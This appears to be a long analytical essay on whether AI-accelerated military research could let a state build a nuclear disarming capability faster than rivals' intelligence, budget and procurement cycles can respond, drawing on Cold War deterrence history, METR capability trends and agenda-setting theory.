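# Whether AI-speed military buildups could outpace rivals' political and bureaucratic reaction cycles

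## What it would mean for a buildup to outrun a rival's response

Nuclear deterrence discourages an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat holds only if some of a country's nuclear weapons, and the people and networks that control them, can survive an enemy's first attack. Since the 1950s the major nuclear powers have built weapons and sensors that endangered each other's forces, and the endangered side has generally had years to hide its missiles, protect them or build more. Some analysts argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could shorten such a buildup to a few years by doing much of the research, design and engineering that makes new weapons slow and expensive to develop. A rival would have to notice the buildup, choose a response, pay for it and put it into service before the new weapons were operational.

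Whether a government could manage that depends on its intelligence services, its legislature and its arms factories at least as much as on its scientists. No AI-driven buildup of this kind has happened yet, so the evidence comes from the Cold War, from records of how long weapons programs take, and from forecasts.

### Second-strike capability

A country has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that owning nuclear weapons did not guarantee this capability. Many of his contemporaries assumed that two nuclear-armed countries would deter each other automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking the United States would be madness even if it had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers against ten thousand Soviet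 missiles. Wohlstetter objected that Rovere took the delivery of the ten bombs for granted. Even if the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack on it. A 1959 commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, concluded that a country should measure its deterrent by "what we would have left".

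Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike deter one by making it suicidal. In a podcast interview published by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that once both sides can do unacceptable damage after absorbing a strike, disputes between them depend mostly on which side will run the greater risk of escalation, and much less on which is richer or better armed. Winter-Levy gave Russia as an example. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited leverage over Russia on matters that Russia would risk nuclear war to protect. A state that could disarm Russia would be much less constrained.

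Countries protect their nuclear forces in different ways. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which they can move and hide.

### Three ways to undermine it

Lalwani listed three ways to eliminate a rival's ability to retaliate: destroy its nuclear forces, disable the networks that command them, or build missile defenses good enough to stop whatever it still launches. Wohlstetter had earlier approached the problem from the defender's side, listing six things a retaliatory force must do. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defenses there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker can concentrate on whichever of these the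 defender finds hardest.

A counterforce strike tries to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Silos are in known locations, but destroying one takes close to a direct hit. Submarines and mobile launchers are fragile but hard to find. The attacker would have to find nearly all of them at the same time, since a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

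Command and control means the satellites, radars, bunkers and radio links that leaders use to learn of an attack and order a response. The American network has more than 150 systems. Some command bunkers lie about 700 meters underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Retaliation can also happen without a living government. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for the commander to open after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. Winter-Levy therefore treated cyberattacks on these networks largely as a way to give the attacker time to hunt down submarines and launchers.

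Interception comes last, and physics and cost have both worked against it. A defense has less than 30 minutes to detect missiles, track them as they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a long technical assessment, Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, counts 44 US interceptors, each with 55 percent accuracy. If one were fired at each of 44 warheads, they would stop about 24. In the 1960s the Air Force general Glenn Kent spent most of a year studying every means of limiting damage to the United States, from offensive weapons to fallout shelters. The study concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such investment at less expense with a larger attack, as Kent records in *Thinking About America's Defense*. US policy moved toward securing the country's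 own second strike.

Kent's finding rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel a given amount of the other side's spending. The argument about AI is largely that this ratio could flip. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense. Those prices are hypothetical, and Pimpale treats the cost reduction as the central uncertainty in the case for missile defense.

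The three methods also make up for each other's failures. Suppose a defender has 400 warheads and the attacker destroys 95 percent of them before launch. If missile defense stops four out of five of the remaining 20, four get through. Without missile defense, the attacker would have to destroy 99 percent of the warheads before launch to get the same result. A disarming capability is therefore any combination of means that destroys or blocks so much of a rival's force that the attacker could tolerate the rest. How much a government would tolerate is a political judgment that may change with the leader and the crisis.

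### The two speeds

Winter-Levy described the critical question as one of relative speed, comparing how many months or years AI takes to progress and produce an advantage with how long the states whose arsenals it threatens take to adapt. If the advantage comes first, the threatened state goes through a window of vulnerability, when the attacker's new capability works but the defender's response does not yet.

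Such a window could open because the technology advanced extremely fast, as in a "fast takeoff", the term writers on AI use for a rise from roughly human to far superhuman ability within weeks or months. It could also open because a government reacted slowly to technology advancing at an ordinary pace, and something like that may have happened already. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy cited research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green that attributes part of the Soviets' vulnerability to their slow adaptation. He added that the American advantage never came close to allowing a complete disarming strike.

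*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, attributes the survival of deterrence partly to luck and partly to the slow arrival of new weapons. Long-range missiles, multiple warheads and thermonuclear bombs came separately, so rivals had time to protect their forces against each. In the essay's hypothetical, the United States acquires a finished force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still depended on bombers and had no nuclear submarine in service. Both sides would have been strongly tempted to strike.

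Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) apply the same worry to planning cycles in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast, so that a decade brings a century's worth of progress. Before the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines first deployed, the science of finding submarines would have passed the level otherwise expected fifty years after that submarine retired. This is a thought experiment with an assumed multiplier, and a scientific result is still some way from a working network of sensors across an ocean. The attacker's own bureaucracy could also cause delays. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought AI's effect on the military would depend mainly on "the assimilation process". An attacker that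 takes a month to invent a way to track submarines may still need years to build the equipment, rewrite its war plans and train people to trust it.

### The four stages of a response

The defender's reaction cycle is the time from the first visible sign of a threat to a working response. It has four stages.

Noticing starts when a sign of the buildup appears and ends when people with authority accept that it means danger. This can take a long time. Anyone who tracks orbits can see a row of new radar satellites, but somebody has to work out that the satellites could follow missile trucks, and then persuade a minister. Deciding means choosing a response and getting the agreement of everyone able to block it. Funding means finding the money, usually through a budget. Fielding covers design, testing, manufacture and training, and ends only when the response works. The stages can overlap, for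 instance when a government pays for design work before it has settled on a final plan, and the whole cycle then takes less time than the stages added together.

Some responses don't require a government to fund or field new forces. A government that already owns mobile launchers can order them out of their garrisons. One with missiles on constant alert can adopt launch on warning, which means firing them on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has landed. A 1975 RAND report published by the National Security Archive (2019) estimated that US Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. For a government that already has such forces, almost all of the delay comes from noticing the buildup and deciding how to respond.

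### The length of the window

Simple arithmetic relates the two speeds. Count the years from the start of the buildup, and suppose the attacker's new capability works after B years. The first visible sign of it comes after s years. The defender's response takes R years from that sign, so it works at s + R. The window opens at B and closes at s + R, which gives its length:

**window of vulnerability = max(0, s + R − B)**

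The zero is there because a response that works before the buildup does leaves no window at all, however early it comes.

An illustrative buildup has B = 4 and s = 1. The four years fall within the range of Pimpale, who estimates that a breakout would take two to five years once a country has a large enough AI lead. The three response times below are also illustrative, though ordinary weapons procurement often takes more than a decade.

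| Response (illustrative) | R, in years | Response works in year | Window, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procurement | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Crash program | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| A response needing only an order | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

The defender escapes the window when R is no greater than its warning time, B − s, which here is three years. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, reasoned in much the same way when he defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, in a speech preserved in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide some missiles, but argued that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". He argued that hidden missiles would be of little use until the Soviets had tested them, trained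 troops and maintained bases, all of which American intelligence could see. In the formula's terms, he was arguing that s would come well before B.

AI may weaken that argument for some kinds of military progress. Winter-Levy distinguished between filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defense, which rivals would see, and using AI to get more out of intelligence a country already collects, which they might not see. If the defender sees no sign of the capability until it works, s equals B and the window is as long as the whole response time, R. The window is then four years for the crash program and about seven months even for the response that needs only an order. If the defender learns of the capability later still, the window is longer than R.

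Shortening the buildup (B) from four years to two, with the first sign still at one year, lengthens the window against ordinary procurement from 12 years to 14. But even a ten-year buildup would have beaten ordinary procurement by six years, so a government that can respond only through its normal procurement system would be outrun with or without AI. AI makes the difference when the government can mount a crash program, which would close the window against a five-year buildup but leave a three-year window against a two-year one.

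### What the formula leaves out

Real responses arrive in stages, though the arithmetic treats both the threat and the response as either absent or complete. A defender two years into a crash program might have no new submarines yet but could have put netting over roads, built decoy launchers and bought faster trucks, which Lalwani and Winter-Levy cite as cheap ways to complicate an attack. Whether a partial response is enough depends on an old dispute. Many academic theorists hold that an attacker who destroys 90 percent of a large arsenal gains nothing useful, since the remaining 10 percent would still devastate its cities. By that reasoning, a modest response closes the window early. The "damage limitation" school, which has long shaped US policy, sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. In its view the window can stay partly open for years, and an attacker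 might exploit it for leverage without firing anything.

Programs already under way shorten R, sometimes drastically. If a defender is twelve years into a fifteen-year program when the first sign appears, only three years remain, and the twelve-year window in the example shrinks to nothing. The United States planned for this in the 1960s. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a strategic-forces paper for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, budgeted about $115 million in 1967 for Air Force and Polaris research programs on penetration aids, devices that help warheads get past missile defenses. The research was meant to let the country deploy them "within intelligence lead times" on a Soviet anti-missile system, so the Pentagon was in effect paying for the early part of a response before it knew whether it would need the rest.

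An attacker would also have doubts about its own capability, because nobody can rehearse destroying every enemy submarine, silo and launcher at once. Lalwani asked what a president would do if advisers announced that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not risk the country's cities on it. Such doubt delays the date when a capability becomes usable, possibly well past B, and gives the defender longer to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this extra time as the main value of a nuclear arsenal to a state facing a more advanced rival, provided that the state can use the time to build something.

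It is less clear how much this should reassure a defender. Wohlstetter warned against confusing the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. An attacker knows the number and accuracy of its own missiles, can study the defender's weak points for years, and chooses when to strike. Still, a state with an advantage may not use it. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, and Winter-Levy said it held back partly because its leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive strike.

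Doubt can also lead a defender to go through the whole reaction cycle in response to a danger it has misread. In the 1970s many American officials feared a "window of vulnerability" in which new Soviet missiles could destroy the US land-based force in its silos. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2008), the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig concluded that the window never existed, because the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles. He held the fear largely responsible for the American buildup of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

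The same episode shows that a response can be deployed without fixing the weakness that prompted it. The Pentagon planned to shuttle 200 new MX missiles among 5,000 shelters on 8,000 miles of special roads, so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters held missiles. As the Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* recounts, Nevada and Utah rejected the scheme, and the Air Force eventually put 50 of the missiles into existing Minuteman silos, without the mobility that was supposed to protect them. When more accurate American missiles endangered Soviet and Chinese silos, the Soviet Union and China did put a significant share of their long-range missiles on mobile launchers.

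A response can also work only for a while. Wohlstetter thought dispersing bombers to more bases had "only a brief useful life", because an extra Soviet weapon cost much less than an extra American base. Pimpale expects the same pattern on a larger scale, with the AI leader finding ways around each countermeasure faster than the laggard can produce new ones. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that attackers will keep innovating but think the defender has the advantage, because it needs to keep only a few weapons safe, often by low-tech means, while the attacker has to find almost all of the defender's weapons. If Pimpale is right, a single value of R is misleading, since each response that arrives in time may only start another race with a shorter B.

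## Why AI-driven military progress might outrun governments

The argument is that AI could shorten a buildup by first speeding up research on AI itself. The better systems that result would speed up military research, and then the design and production of weapons. Meanwhile, the threatened government would notice, decide and buy at its usual pace.

This argument involves three claims: AI is improving fast, weapons will improve fast as a result, and a military will quickly field the ability to disarm a rival. Discussions often treat these as one claim, but they need separate evidence because each could be true while the next is false.

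### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measurements of AI progress come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then gives models the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, with a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

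The doubling time has been shrinking. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The new figure is about 110 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already estimated tenfold yearly growth but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026.

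AI is probably causing part of this acceleration. With access to internal data from the AI company Anthropic, METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research explained most of the difference. Outsiders cannot check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR said that much of that evidence had several plausible readings. Some economic models predict far more than a doubling, including models mentioned in METR's summary of a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

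METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

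A larger limitation is the kind of work METR measures. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful.

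### Two earlier forecasts

Two widely read works made the argument before most of these measurements existed: *Situational Awareness* (2024), by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Pruet and colleagues say both examine how rapid progress could turn even a small initial lead in AI into a decisive national advantage. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that models would do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and *AI 2027* imagined this happening that year.

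*AI 2027* is the easier of the two to check, because its forecasts included time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's measure of these horizons the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. In the summer of 2025, the scenario looked too fast. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum thread started by tdo (2025), noted that on the scenario's accelerating curve, models would complete four-hour tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2025. OpenAI's newly released GPT-5 had a time horizon of 25 minutes at that success rate, and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent.

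Then progress picked up. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed in January 2026 that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours (with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours), and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours was close to her original guess, though METR had changed its tasks in between and estimates for long tasks are noisy.

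GPT-5's 80 percent horizon was a little under a fifth of its 50 percent horizon. If that ratio still held in November 2026, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours could do five-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. By this rough conversion, models reached the level the scenario set for the end of 2025 in 2026, less than a year late. That delay makes little difference to a government whose weapons programs take a decade or more.

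Even if the AI forecast is right, a small lead is decisive only if a small difference in AI makes a large difference in weapons. Pruet and colleagues contrast a world where capabilities improve gradually as resources grow with one where they jump at some threshold. A slight lead matters far more in the second. So far METR's trend has been steep but fairly smooth. Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China by about seven months. At the November pace, the length of tasks AI can complete nearly doubles twice in that time, to about four times as long. Nobody has shown how much that increase would help a military find submarines or intercept missiles.

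### From better AI to better military science

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, describes defense planning as relying on two clocks. One marks the pace of a country's own weapons programs, and the other marks the pace of science, which determines what an adversary might build. Planners could estimate what technology a submarine would face over its service life as long as the two clocks stayed roughly in step, but the paper predicts that AI will put them out of step.

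The evidence comes from three fields with some military relevance. In a recurring competition to predict protein structures, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 percent in 1994 to 32 percent in 2016. At that rate, researchers would not have matched the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold until the 2070s. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a speedup that faster hardware alone would not have delivered until 2045. In materials science, AI found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, about 160 years' worth at researchers' previous rate of about 2,500 a year.

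The sums are right, but these are celebrated successes picked after the fact, so they are weak evidence about the average field. All three are also computational results, and an engineer who wants a new compound for a missile's heat shield still has to make it, shape it and test it in flight. Pruet and colleagues acknowledged in February 2026 that researchers had made very few measurements of AI's effect on science and had "no sound ability to project into the future". They cite both Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could slow science down if good predictions let researchers keep flawed theories for longer.

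The Los Alamos paper makes a stronger case about the cost of testing ideas. Suppose six mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, look for a faster way to factor large numbers, which would break some codes. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of more than a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Running them makes sense even if each attempt has only a tiny fraction of the human team's chance of success. Generous and colleagues call this "scientific strip-mining".

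Rapid AI-driven military progress depends on results being quick and easy to check. Factoring fits well, since anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors. The paper puts the design of shaped explosive charges and new methods of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class, which is less convincing. A simulation can screen such ideas, but only as well as it represents the real explosion or ocean, and eventually somebody has to detonate the charge or take the sensor to sea. Military progress may therefore be very uneven, with code-breaking and cyberattack advancing much faster than submarine detection, which has to wait for sea trials. As of November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though they noted that a country with such a breakthrough would try to hide it.

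### A century of undersea sensing in ten years

Pruet and colleagues use a submarine example to show how far AI-driven progress could outrun military planning. If science advanced ten times faster from 2030, the science of 2040 would be what planners might otherwise have expected in 2130. Columbia-class submarines are due to serve until late in the century. If the last one retires around 2080, the science of 2040 would be fifty years beyond what their designers had to plan for.

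The result depends almost entirely on the assumed multiplier. Smaller ones give very different results:

| Assumed speed-up from 2030 | Science available in 2040 would otherwise have come in |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2050 |
| 3 times | 2060 |
| 5 times | 2080 |
| 10 times | 2130 |

A navy might cope with a doubling in the pace of scientific progress through ordinary upgrades, since that would bring the science of 2050 forward only to 2040. It would take a fivefold speed-up to bring the science expected at the boats' assumed retirement date forward to 2040. NATO's science organization studies how long such advances usually take, but Pruet and colleagues think AI's effect is too uncertain to quantify at present.

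A "year of progress" is also an unreliable unit, because discoveries may not come at a steady rate however many researchers are at work. Submarine detection is one example. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that seawater blocks almost all electromagnetic radiation, that only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. He cited a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. It is unclear whether a century of research at the old pace would overcome these obstacles.

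The most concrete route Pruet and colleagues describe is the discovery of better superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough. Superconducting sensors can detect the faint magnetic disturbance of a metal hull, and they would be more practical in the field if the materials worked at higher temperatures. AI shows promise in the search for such materials, but no one has confirmed a breakthrough. Even after a breakthrough, the attacker would need to mass-produce the material, build the sensors, and spread them across an ocean on drones or buoys that need power and repair.

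### From designs to fielded weapons

Pimpale makes the most detailed argument that that gap could be crossed quickly, based mainly on cost. Pimpale argues that by the mid-2030s, AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture, even without better robots. Large fleets of radar satellites could then look for submarine wakes and track mobile launchers, while cheap interceptors stopped the missiles that survived a first strike. Better guidance would let the attacker use much smaller warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make a strike easier for leaders to consider.

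The cost forecast draws on the financial accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales took 21 to 22 percent, and production took the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made all the research, engineering and administration free, total costs would fall to roughly between a third and a half of their old level. For total costs to fall to a tenth, production costs would also have to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

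Pimpale answers that production costs include a good deal of engineering work, and that bought-in parts are often expensive for reasons AI could remove. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference is research and testing, spread over a small number of units. Large savings are therefore plausible, but the tenfold figure is still a forecast, and testing involves physical as well as intellectual work.

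The cost estimate for the missile shield is even less certain. Pimpale estimates that 100,000 interceptors in orbit would cost around $20 billion. Half of that pays for launches at $100 per kilogram, which assumes that SpaceX's Starship becomes fully reusable. The current price is about $1,600 per kilogram. The other half assumes interceptors at $100,000 each, the middle of a range that Pimpale calls a guess. An official estimate for a similar American project in 1988 is equivalent to roughly $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. With current launch prices and those older unit costs, the constellation would cost about $250 billion to $310 billion. The United States, which spends over $800 billion a year on defense, could still afford that over several years, but only as one of its largest programs.

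The estimate of two to five years for a breakout is an informed judgment that is not based on a model. Pimpale describes the analysis as qualitative, partly because much of the relevant information is classified, and does not settle how large an AI lead is needed. The lower end of the range is also hard to reconcile with the three to five years that Pimpale allows for building missile defenses, "what makes the whole scheme viable". *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* calls even the Trump administration's three-year estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, generous.

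Two years would be enough if much of the construction had started before the AI lead appeared. That could happen, since the United States is already working on Golden Dome and plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. But starting construction early also warns rivals early, which gives them more time to react than a short breakout alone would.

Pimpale's timetable may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Pimpale assumes that 2026 models can do one-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability and expects models to handle multi-day tasks in the early 2030s. If the task length at 80 percent reliability grows as fast as METR's measure at 50 percent, it would reach three working days in 2027. Manufacturing is more likely to delay the timetable. Pimpale concedes that building hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent quality takes know-how that engineers mostly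 carry in their heads, and that launch rates would limit deployment.

Pimpale also points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. If a program normally takes T years, and AI does a share p of the work k times faster, the new duration is:

**T × (1 − p + p/k)**

If AI works ten times as fast as people and can do half the work of a ten-year program, the program still takes five and a half years. Cutting it to four years requires AI to do two-thirds of the work, and cutting it to two requires nearly nine-tenths. Making the AI faster hardly helps, because the remaining time is spent on experiments, construction and training.

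### The attacker's own delays

The argument's last step assumes that the defender's institutions stay slow, and there is good evidence that they are slow. The first Columbia-class boat will take about eleven years from the formal start of construction, and even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade, according to Generous and colleagues. But these figures describe how long the United States takes to build weapons, so they would apply to an American buildup as much as to an American response.

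The main objection to this argument is that an attacker also has to test its equipment, train crews, write doctrine and persuade leaders, so AI that invents things faster may only lengthen the queue of inventions waiting for those steps. Pruet and colleagues report that Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared the military to someone facing a feast with their jaw wired shut. According to the 2025 Los Alamos paper, the US national security establishment could barely use the most powerful models for its most consequential work, because it lacked computing infrastructure and flexible procurement, while China's military had much closer ties to its AI companies.

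Some of the testing would also give the attacker away. Certain beam weapons from the 1980s draw their power from a nuclear explosion, so developing them further would require nuclear tests. The United States, Russia and China last carried out such tests in the 1990s, and Pimpale expects resuming them to alert the target. An attacker could keep its program secret by testing less, but its leaders would then have less reason to trust the result.

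A country can quietly test many parts of a disarming strike. Its navy can track foreign submarines for years and compare its predictions with where the boats turn up. But it cannot practice hitting all of them at once while the enemy reacts, and small failure rates compound quickly. If a strike must destroy ten targets and has an independent 95 percent chance against each, it destroys all ten only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent each, that rises to only about 90 percent.

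Showing that a system is 99 percent reliable takes around 300 trials without a failure. METR estimates that measuring a 99 percent time horizon for AI models would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, with almost no mistakes in how the tasks are set up or scored. Its published trend is for tasks that models fail half the time. A government that relied on AI to plan a disarming strike would need far higher reliability, and the plan would be much harder to check than software.

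A possible reply is that a small group with automated planners could skip much of this. Pimpale expects AI agents to write documentation, instantly share what they know and coordinate large projects that are now split among isolated teams. Each human contractor needs a security clearance, but one cleared AI system could do the work of thousands. A leader with a loyal staff and such a system might draft war plans, run simulations and prepare training courses without involving most of the defense ministry, so fewer people could object or leak. Some of the experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed worried about AI concentrating decisions in this way.

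The reply is more convincing for delays caused by paperwork and coordination, which take up much of the time in a large weapons program, than for delays caused by physical work. Pimpale expects AI to do little to speed up missile silo construction, for example, and crews would still need time with the real equipment.

The argument is weakest on whether a disarming strike would work. AI models do best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can check that every enemy submarine has been located until the attack begins. A small group might therefore save time mainly by accepting weaker proof. A cautious government could spend years on tests and exercises before trusting a disarming capability, while a leader surrounded by a few loyal advisers might trust it much sooner and could be wrong to do so.

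## How states notice a threat: sudden shocks and gradual change

Leaders have to take a threat seriously before their government can decide how to respond. A minister who receives a report about a rival's AI laboratories is also dealing with wars, elections and the budget, and most warnings ministers receive come to nothing. Political scientists have studied how problems get leaders' attention mainly in domestic policy, after oil spills, hurricanes and epidemics. Their explanation also fits the American rearmament of 1950 surprisingly well.

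### How a problem reaches the agenda

The standard account is political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which divides policymaking into three streams that run largely independently of each other. The problem stream contains everything competing for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which specialists have often worked on for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what officials believe the public mood is. A major change becomes possible when the three streams come together in a "window of opportunity", in which officials are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is available and leaders have a motive to adopt it.

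Policymakers notice problems partly through indicators, such as casualty statistics or missile counts, and partly through feedback on existing programs. Kingdon thought these were often too weak by themselves to draw attention. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his remark that problems "need a little push", which might be a crisis, a powerful symbol or something that happens to a policymaker personally. Kingdon called such a push a focusing event.

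Thomas Birkland, a specialist in disaster policy, tightened that loose definition in 1997. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, and that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm later. The harm falls on an identifiable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at virtually the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which events will hold people's attention. Many disasters change nothing, and DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, give the example of school shootings in the United States. These dominate the news but seldom lead to new policy because opposing sides flood the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

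Even a shock that holds attention may achieve little if nobody has a proposal ready. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that attention often moves to another problem before officials can consider options from scratch, so most windows for major change close unused. Successful advocates therefore prepare early. Kingdon described them as people who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation long before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, but the years of argument had already produced options. The spill broke the deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

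A defense ministry has more trouble than most departments responding while the public is still alarmed by a shock. Its staff can take many months to work out how to hide missile launchers or protect submarines. If they start only after the shock, public alarm and demand for a plan may fade before the plan is ready.

Slow trends have the opposite difficulty, since they leave plenty of time to prepare but put little pressure on anyone to start. They can still prompt preparation if people fear where they are leading. From the mid-2000s, human cases of bird flu accumulated over several years, and American policymakers used the time to revise both the organization of health emergencies and the liability laws for vaccines. The disease had gained worldwide attention in 2005, and concern grew early the next year that it might begin to spread from person to person. Amending a liability law, however,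 costs much less than building submarines. Case counts alone also prompt attention less reliably. When DeLeo and colleagues compared the case counts of outbreaks between 1995 and 2020 with mentions in the Congressional Record and the *New York Times*, only those for SARS and COVID-19 had a statistically significant effect on both.

COVID-19 showed how fast a frightened legislature can act. In March 2020 the first American emergency act, worth $8.3 billion, became law two days after its introduction, and a $2 trillion package followed within the month. But the eleven COVID laws that Congress enacted by the autumn paid for testing, treatment and economic relief, and none was designed to prevent another pandemic. A country facing a rival that could disarm it needs the kind of preparation that the bird flu scare produced, because relief spending after a nuclear attack would come too late to deter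 it.

### Warning without action

A government may fail to respond to a threat because it lacks information or because it does not act on the information it has. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Richard Betts (1978) blamed the major intelligence failures mainly on the leaders who received the intelligence, and much less on the analysts. Leaders often dismissed correct estimates. Betts later applied the same argument in *Surprise Attack* to Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, in which the victims had missed repeated opportunities to react to clear warnings.

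One of Betts's examples shows how a false alarm can lead sensible people to ignore a later, correct warning. In May 1973 the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it did in October, when Egypt and Syria attacked. The May alarm proved false, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with the intelligence officers he had disagreed with. When he was right in the autumn, he could not persuade his colleagues.

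Doubting a warning of war is also usually correct. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and denied every prediction of war. "I was only wrong twice," the man supposedly said. A skeptic about rare disasters can go decades without an error and will have a better record than colleagues who worry. Accurate warnings can even discredit the people who give them. If an attacker calls off an assault because it has lost surprise, the analysts who predicted the assault appear to have been wrong.

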